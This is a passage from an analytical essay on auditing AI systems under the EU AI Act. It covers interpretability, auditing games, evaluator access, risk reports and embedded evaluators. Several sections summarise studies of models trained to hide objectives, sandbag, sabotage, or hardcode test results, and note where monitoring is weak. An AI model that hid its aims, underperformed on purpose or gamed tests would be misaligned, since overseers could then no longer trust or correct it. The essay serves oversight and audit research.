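The AI Act doesn't require mechanistic interpretability either. Mahale calls it the obvious source of evidence for the Act's technical documentation, but Annex IV requires a description of the system's "general logic", which a provider can write from its design records and test results. For claims about hidden objectives, the 2026 proposal by Seth and Sankarapu is more realistic. They would limit the weight that legal texts give to behavioural tests and extend the voluntary access that outside evaluators receive before a model's release. Evaluators could then use probes, swap internal activity between runs, and compare a model before and after training.

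Knowing a model's mechanism is currently most useful to the developer. Suppose the developer of a recruiting tool suspects that the model infers age from graduation years and outdated software skills. Changing the graduation year on a CV would test one of these clues, but the model might use others that nobody has thought of. The developer could look for features that respond to signs of age, suppress them across 1,000 CVs and see whether older applicants' ratings rise. If they do, the developer has found a problem and a possible place to fix it, but if they don't, the developer may have picked the wrong features.

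For this purpose it is enough to know that a group of features representing age lowers the rating, without a list of the layers involved. Williams and colleagues compare the choice of level to biology, where scientists may study an organ, a cell or a molecule depending on what they want to explain or change. A coarser statement can also be more stable. In Mahale's experiment, the most common statement for an affected person accounted for 47.9 percent of settings in the most detailed version and 72.9 percent in the coarsest. But even the coarsest version failed the 80 percent test, and it gave the person very little information.

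An outside auditor with enough expertise and access to the weights could repeat the developer's experiment. The publicly available package *circuit-tracer*, on PyPI, builds influence graphs for models with suitable transcoders and lets users change the features, so software is not the main obstacle. The auditor would also need the list of features, the settings and the failed attempts, because a provider could otherwise run many analyses and present only the one that suits it.

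The employer that uses the tool usually has neither the model's weights nor the expertise to analyse them. It could use a short report of the result, such as how many points the ratings of older applicants changed by, but it would have to trust whoever ran the test. A graph for each applicant would be impractical. Lindsey and colleagues need one to two hours to understand a successful graph, before any follow-up tests. At 90 minutes each, 500 applications would take 750 hours, even if every graph succeeded and each rating were a single token.

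A graph would be no more useful to a rejected applicant than a bare formula. The applicant needs to know that the tool treated an old graduation year as a disadvantage. The provider may have discovered this by experimenting on the model's internal features, but the applicant can contest the rejection without knowing about them.

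## Auditors looking for a planted objective

An auditor who searches a recruiting system for bias and finds none can't tell whether the system is fair or the search missed the bias. Researchers can test auditing tools by planting a fault. They train a model to behave badly in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what is wrong with it, and see which tools help them find the fault.

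In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to keep this aim secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the aim. Some of the evidence came from inside the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the aim by inspecting which of the model's features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no internal access, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In that message, it may mention things it has learned to leave out of its answers.

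People can play such an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the planted objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat the game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and agents tended to fixate on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents.

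Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to the agents' success. The fault may have been easy to find by searching. Sheshadri and colleagues took from this experiment the idea of training a model on documents that describe the unwanted behaviour, and a search can find the fault stated outright in such documents. A recruiting tool that learned its bias from old hiring decisions would have no such document in its training data.

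### Questioning the model or looking inside it

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to hide a secret word, a secret instruction or the user's gender. Another language model then tried to guess the secret. Techniques that used only the trained model's input and output text worked best in all three settings. Tools that examined the model's internals also helped, but less.

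AuditBench repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent could chat with the model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

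| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three unusual ways of prompting, such as starting the model's answer for it | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering, which shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

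The benefit of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents and were less thoroughly trained not to confess, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. Among models more thoroughly trained not to confess, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

An internal tool made a clear difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that listed active features, several of which concerned AI governance. But starting the model's answers for it, with the helper model writing the prompts, worked in 15.

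The agent also failed to use good evidence from other tools. Some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into their code. The feature list pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty misled the agent, because the models then said they had faults they didn't have. The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

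Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and they expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. Until then, anyone who reports that a method "reveals" hidden behaviour should specify whether an auditor found the behaviour with it or whether its output only contained a clue.

### When the model's own explanation is true, false or missing

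Tools that inspect a model's internals should be most useful when the model's explanations of itself are unreliable. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) tested this with 720 small models. Each answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten characteristics. A third of the models had learned to explain their true rule, a third had learned to give a false one, and a third had no training in explanation. An auditing program saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

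| What the program saw | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| The decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| The decisions and circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add. If the auditor makes the best possible use of all evidence, the gain in accuracy is at most

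√(½ × I)

where *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from earlier decisions and from the model's explanation. If *I* is 0.02 (in units based on the natural logarithm), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and looking inside the model adds nothing.

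Relevance patching, the tool that helped most, uses the model's internals to calculate how much each characteristic contributed to a decision. It therefore needs white-box access, but it produces a feature attribution, which is an input-output explanation. Circuit tracing, which aims at a mechanistic explanation, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference when they examined what several of the tools measured. The scores from relevance patching depended mainly on whether a characteristic was part of the hidden rule. Those from several other tools depended more on which characteristic it was, so they showed that the model represented the car's colour, for example, but not whether colour mattered to the decision.

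The experiment may understate how well questioning works, though. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that training on bare yes-or-no answers had damaged some of these models. One gave no reason when asked for one. A commercial model would be very unlikely to have this problem.

Wang and colleagues then planted biases closer to those a regulator might look for. Their medical models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, chose aggressive treatment for young patients, or gave Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it slightly worse at finding the age bias. Without internal tools, the auditor did much better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation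 of 0.79). Written reasoning can therefore help an auditor find a bias, even though it often leaves out what drove an answer.

### Innocent models among the suspects

AuditBench gave the agent no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) could measure them because it included harmless models. In this study, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic gave auditors five models. Two performed below their real ability on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits.

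After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal models as underperforming. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

The auditors' internal tool, a probe for deception, correctly flagged one underperformer on many tests, but it also reacted to the harmless habits. Further training worked better. Training on a single test question with its correct answer fully restored the performance of both underperformers. However, further training sometimes improved the other models too, so it was more reliable for removing underperformance than for identifying which models were underperforming.

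In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a much better result without looking inside the models. They tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who normally does this job correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent's summary reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The averages obscured clear evidence against the other two, which the researcher found by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

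The two results are consistent because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide. Behavioural testing can be quick and accurate when a model misbehaves openly and someone reads the transcripts, but it can fail badly when a developer has trained the model to pass the tests.

### Five types of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes an auditor's access to the model from access to information about its development.

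| Type of access | What the auditor gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, searches for harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | More targeted searches |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, but no copy of its weights | Gradients, tracing of mechanisms, further training |
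| White-box | Everything, including the weights | The same, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision during development |

Their main argument against relying on black-box access is that nobody can try every input, so tests can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Many conversations without pandering are weak evidence that it doesn't. It is stronger evidence if a classifier can't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, because the model can hardly adapt to something it doesn't represent.

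The example is fair, but only if the classifier is good enough to find political views that the model does represent.

**Strength of behavioural tests.** Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told European legislators in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more moderate. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since the results show how the system behaves, and considers when an auditor needs more. AuditBench supports this view up to a point, as its best tools were all black-box. But those tools need access that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, such as the ability to start the model's answer or have it write the user's message. A contract that promises only "black-box access" could exclude them. Taylor and colleagues' experiment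 is a clear counterexample to Google's claim that better methods than source code access will always exist.

An audit with internal access can still take a lot of work. Sheshadri and colleagues had to put the raw output of some internal tools through several filters before an agent could use it, and Taylor and colleagues' auditors spent 240 hours on five models with little success. Internal tools can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. For models that gave false explanations or none, the lead of relevance patching in *Pando* roughly doubled, to about 10 points, when only three decisions were known instead of ten. But saving queries matters little when an auditor can query a recruiting tool thousands of times for a few euros. Casper and colleagues make a stronger case that access to documents saves work. Developers may spend weeks finding the right settings for further training,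 and an auditor who receives those settings doesn't have to repeat the search.

A developer may fear that auditors will leak the weights, which would expose trade secrets and could help people misuse the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists the lower risk of leaks as an advantage of black-box access. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers, work in a secure room on its premises, or sign confidentiality terms like those financial auditors accept. They admit that building an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some internal data. The experiments did not test for leaks, but their most successful methods do not require auditors to have a copy of the weights. Both relevance patching and the further training that exposed Taylor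 and colleagues' underperformers could be run on the developer's machines. Security is therefore a good reason to give auditors de facto white-box access rather than a copy of the weights, but a weak reason to limit them to black-box access.

### The answer is known in advance

All these experiments are limited because somebody already knew the answer. The agent in AuditBench was told there was something to find, and a judge with the solution marked its guesses. Even in a successful run, nine of the ten guesses could be wrong, and nobody in a real audit could tell which guess was right.

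Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in several ways. They adjusted the training so that each version of a habit appeared about equally often, but some versions were still much easier to find with tools that examine a model's internals. One tool, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, led to the right answer in 41.1 percent of cases when the researchers had trained the habit into a model directly, but in 16.3 percent when the model had picked it up from another trained model's answers.

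The best results in that study also generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the habit. An auditor of a commercial model may not have such a version, and often none exists, because the fault may have been there from the start.

The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often auditors would find real faults, and even the ranking of tools may change with the model. The failures should be more informative. Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover a simple rule with ten labelled characteristics is unlikely to cope with a real audit. That seems right for most of the tools they tested, although Wang and colleagues' findings about damaged models show that some failures may be artefacts too. Some planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones, since Taylor and colleagues let one team design models to defeat the other.

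### What an auditor should ask for

In the successful searches, the auditor often got a lead and then checked it against the model's behaviour. In one of Anthropic's examples, an internal tool suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. A lead doesn't have to be a complete or fully faithful explanation, because a wrong one wastes only the time needed to check it. An auditor of a recruiting tool would therefore get more from even a rough list of the characteristics that moved each rating than from a full circuit for one applicant. The auditor should base the finding on the check, such as a comparison of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age.

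None of the experiments gave one group of auditors only the documents and another only the weights, so they don't show which matters more. The answer probably depends on how the fault arose. If a recruiting tool was trained on ten years of hiring decisions and learned from them to mark down older applicants, the training data may be the best evidence. The auditor can compare how often the company rejected older and younger applicants with the same qualifications, without examining the model. An earlier version of the model would also help by showing whether the bias existed before the company trained the model on those decisions.

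If the provider wants to hide a fault that it planted or knows about, documents are much weaker evidence, because the provider wrote them and chose which data to hand over. The auditor then needs to examine the model itself and, above all, needs permission to train it further. A private auditor gets only the access its contract grants, so it should ask for both kinds of access before it knows what sort of fault it is looking for.

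## What frontier developers show the AI Office and outside evaluators

A private auditor has to negotiate for access to a model, but the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to keep certain documents and give them to the AI Office on request. A company that builds a recruiting tool on another company's model also depends on such documents, because it has no inside knowledge of that model.

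### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities. Annex XI requires this documentation to cover the model's architecture and size, its training data, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the provider designed the model to optimise. Companies that build on the model receive less information, but it must be enough to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits and let them meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum they must receive, which does not include the reasons for design choices or the optimisation target. The maker of the recruiting tool may therefore learn how long a CV the model can read, but not which behaviour the provider rewarded in training.

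Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

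Neither article requires an explanation of single outputs or of the model's internal steps.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies documents that providers can use to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but providers who don't sign must show by other means that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

The Code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form that marks whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers of those models must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time they release the model in the EU. They may redact it only where national security law requires them to.

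| Document | What it must contain | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation form | Architecture, size, training stages, sources of data | System-level |
| Documentation form | Key design choices and the reasons for them | System-level, for authorities only |
| Safety report | The principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, what it should refuse | Intended behaviour |
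| Safety report | The model's capabilities and tendencies, with random samples of inputs and outputs from evaluations | Observed behaviour |
| Safety report | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, and when that reasoning would no longer hold | An argument built on the other items |

The AI Office can compare a model's intended behaviour with its observed behaviour. If a provider writes that its model should refuse to help with cyberattacks, and the samples show it helping, the Office has found a fault without knowing anything about the model's internals. No item calls for a mechanistic explanation. The Code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning only as an example of an emerging safety measure.

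An authority also needs to know who at the company can answer its questions. Commitment 8 of the Code requires providers to assign four responsibilities for risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this assignment because it is the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying.

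### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. An unfaithful explanation is therefore punishable in itself, although misleading answers are hard to detect.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it received is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API, the interface programs use to query it, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

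Article 92 doesn't mention access to weights or internal activity, or permission to train the model further. Further training exposed the underperforming models in Taylor and colleagues' auditing experiment. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include all three, but a provider could dispute whether they are appropriate in a given case. The article leaves the detailed arrangements, including the selection of experts, to Commission implementing acts.

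The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By early December it was assessing the replies and had not announced the formal investigations that Stanciuc reported as possible.

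The last question is the hardest to answer through documentation, because a company that can't monitor its model well may not know how much it misses. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results.

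### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a company can argue for such a declaration at length. It is a voluntary document under Anthropic's own safety policy, separate from the report that the Code requires. Part of the 186-page report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

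Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. The argument depends mostly on four of them, and each of the four needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What a reviewer would need in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests that still work if a model underperforms on purpose |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Records of misbehaviour, including cases that look minor |
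| Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | Evidence that something is absent |
| Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | Figures on how much bad behaviour the safeguards miss |

For the third claim, Anthropic combines four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment of those models. Anthropic judges that two of these lines show such misalignment is "unlikely" and that the other two show it is only "somewhat unlikely".

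Whether four moderate arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each argument halves the odds. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, or about 1.5 percent. If they share a weakness and together halve the odds only once, the chance is still 11 percent. Anthropic lists one possible shared weakness in the section's limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

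The section also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which can hardly count as independent evidence about Claude.

### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its explanation of the models and their safeguards without examining either.

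Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

These judgments are compatible, just as a doctor may believe a patient is healthy because the patient is young and still consider the blood test useless. METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken as models improve. If the risk is low because a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the next model needs a new assessment. Reliable safeguards, by contrast, might protect against both models.

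The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples didn't change their view of the overall risk, but they are directly relevant to the claim that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Someone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring, even if everything in that version was true.

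Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR adjusted some wording and clarified some points after feedback but changed no conclusions. That is reassuring about this review but weaker evidence about the arrangement in general, because the public never sees a review that a company has vetoed. OpenAI had similar control in June, when its communications and legal teams had to approve a post by METR (2026) about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

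### More access, more redactions

In November METR published a deeper assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given it extensive internal data. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

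The assessment also shows how a public explanation can be correct but omit important information. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up. The public version said it was considerable but had not yet reached a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

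The difference matters if a model is close to a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could do damage while the company is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo's main example, the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, arose much earlier in development. The AI Act has a similar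 gap because the Code ties the safety report to a model's release, and a developer may use the model internally for months before then.

Both companies have since given outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR and compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside a bank. The Japanese journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that six people can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

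OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, introduces four organisations with separate tasks. The terms for two of them are public in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they see | Internal tools and systems | Selected models and earlier versions, training data, monitoring records | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts |
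| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions, no veto | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | That redactions took place and whether they mattered | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether redactions mattered |

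OpenAI can also ask to delay publication. METR is also tasked with looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a special rule for conversations with staff, under which Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives the company a say over publishing the kind of evidence that documents are least likely to contain.

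OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The criticism is a fair description of the current terms, since Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

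The one advantage of the narrower programme is that someone other than the managers under review will see the evidence, although still within the OpenAI organisation. Transluce will give all its findings, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's disputes over access.

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, is the only one that specialises in mechanistic evidence, and it will analyse the models' internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training, so its assessment is the least directed at outsiders. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

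### Qualified transparency

All these arrangements resemble qualified transparency, an idea the legal scholar Frank Pasquale put forward in 2010. A company shows everything to trusted experts, who are bound to secrecy and examine the system on the public's behalf. The public receives a conclusion it has reason to trust, without competitors learning anything. The CJEU took a similar approach to trade secrets when it sent disputed formulas to an authority or a court.

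Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, argues that the AI Act already puts qualified transparency into practice by giving oversight bodies broad access under a duty of confidentiality. For this to work, the experts need technical and legal expertise, impartiality and the power to enforce their conclusions. Söderlund also distinguishes two reasons a system may be opaque, secrecy and complexity. Even a simple decision tree is a black box to outsiders if its owner keeps it secret, and access solves that problem. A large neural network remains hard to understand even for experts who have access, so qualified transparency helps much less with frontier models than with credit scores.

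Anthropic justifies its programme with an argument much like Pasquale's. It says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. One difference is that Anthropic chose the evaluators.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to decline the job.

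Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with bank examiners is misleading because a bank can't make its examiners leave. The argument about independence is harder to judge. Social ties may make evaluators more lenient without their noticing, but METR's reviews since Gyges's article don't seem lenient. A month after the article, METR publicly called the argument of a company it works with far from adequate. There are also very few people who understand these models well and have no connection to the companies that build them.

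*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises an objection that would apply even if the experts were perfectly independent. It points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Evaluators of misalignment therefore have to rely on judgment, unlike financial auditors, who can check accounts against accounting rules. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't find mistakes in that judgment or use the evidence to develop better methods. METR's experience supports this, because much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion would be most useful for evidence like that.

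Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about methods, such as how often a monitoring system misses a staged attack, because publishing that rate would rarely help a competitor train a better model. The argument is weaker for details of how a company trains its models, where Anthropic's concern about speeding up other developers is reasonable.

The AI Office could also get a second opinion on the secret evidence. Anthropic's redactions bind METR, but they don't limit what the Commission can request under Article 91, as long as it needs the information to assess compliance with the Act. Anthropic can't refuse on grounds of confidentiality, because the Office must protect trade secrets. The Office could ask for the internal version of the risk report, including the withheld examples of weak monitoring, and have experts it chose review it.

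## How a supervisor could test an explanation

An authority that receives a company's explanation still has to check whether it is true. For example, if a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that €300 more in monthly income would have led to approval, someone with access to the scoring model can add €300 to the applicant's income and rerun the model to see whether the result changes to approval.

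### What existing proposals would check

Financial supervisors already have rules for the models that banks use. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) considers how to adapt these rules to AI. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper but doesn't necessarily share its views.

Under their proposals, a bank would set a standard of explainability for each important use and document how its model meets it. The supervisor should be able to tell from the documents why the model made specific predictions. A bank that chose a complex model over a simple one would have to justify the choice, for instance by comparing their performance. If a complex model were clearly better but fell slightly short of the standard, the supervisor could grant a waiver. In return, the bank would have to monitor the model's outputs, test often whether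 they are stable, and install an automatic shutoff for extreme situations.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy first among the problems with explanation methods, but they don't say how a supervisor should find an inaccurate explanation. Stability tests won't find one, because a method that attributes every refusal to income is stable even if the scores depend on postcodes. They also suggest requiring several explanation methods for complex models, which leaves open what the supervisor should do when the methods disagree.

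The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took a more general approach. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, expect an explainable system to:

- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes
- make them understandable to the intended recipients
- describe correctly how it produced the output
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough

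The second and third principles correspond to intelligibility and faithfulness, and Phillips and colleagues collected tests for both. To test intelligibility, researchers show people explanations and ask them to predict the system's output for a new input. To test faithfulness, they remove the inputs that an explanation calls important and measure how much the output changes. Phillips and colleagues set no pass mark for these tests. They found so little research on the fourth principle that they discussed no tests for it.

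Damen, Wiersma and colleagues wrote *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* for internal auditors. These auditors would ask whether a system has an explanation function, whether its users understand it, and whether records show that staff can intervene. If the system has no such function, an auditor could use LIME or SHAP to study the model. This may well reveal a strange dependence on age, but it doesn't verify what the bank tells its customers, because the auditor's explanation would have the same weaknesses as the bank's.

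Their worked example also shows why an auditor should recalculate published figures, because the rows and columns of its results table have probably been swapped. They trained a model on German Credit, a dataset in which 700 of 1,000 loans are good, and tested it on a random fifth of the data. About 140 of the 200 test loans would be expected to be good, but the table gives 165. It gives 141 as the number of loans the model *predicted* to be good. Swapping the labels leaves the accuracy at 74 percent but changes the errors from 38 good borrowers rejected and 14 bad ones accepted to 14 good borrowers rejected and 38 bad ones accepted.

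### Powers under Article 74

The European Commission's *Article 74* page sets out who may examine a high-risk system and how. For a system a bank uses in lending, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, although a member state can choose another. The 2026 amendment, in the version on EUR-Lex, keeps this arrangement even for a bank that builds its scoring system on its own general-purpose model.

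Paragraph 12 gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as it needs them for its tasks. The provider may have to grant this access remotely, for example through an API. Read literally, the paragraph covers documents and data but not running the model.

A supervisor could test an explanation using its powers under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, which Article 74 of the AI Act extends to AI systems. The regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) lets an authority demand technical information, carry out unannounced inspections, obtain product samples under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 lets it inspect and take samples remotely. For a scoring model, a sample would presumably be a copy of the software or an account for querying it.

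The authority can see the source code only after a reasoned request, and only if both of these conditions hold:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of Chapter III.
- It has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

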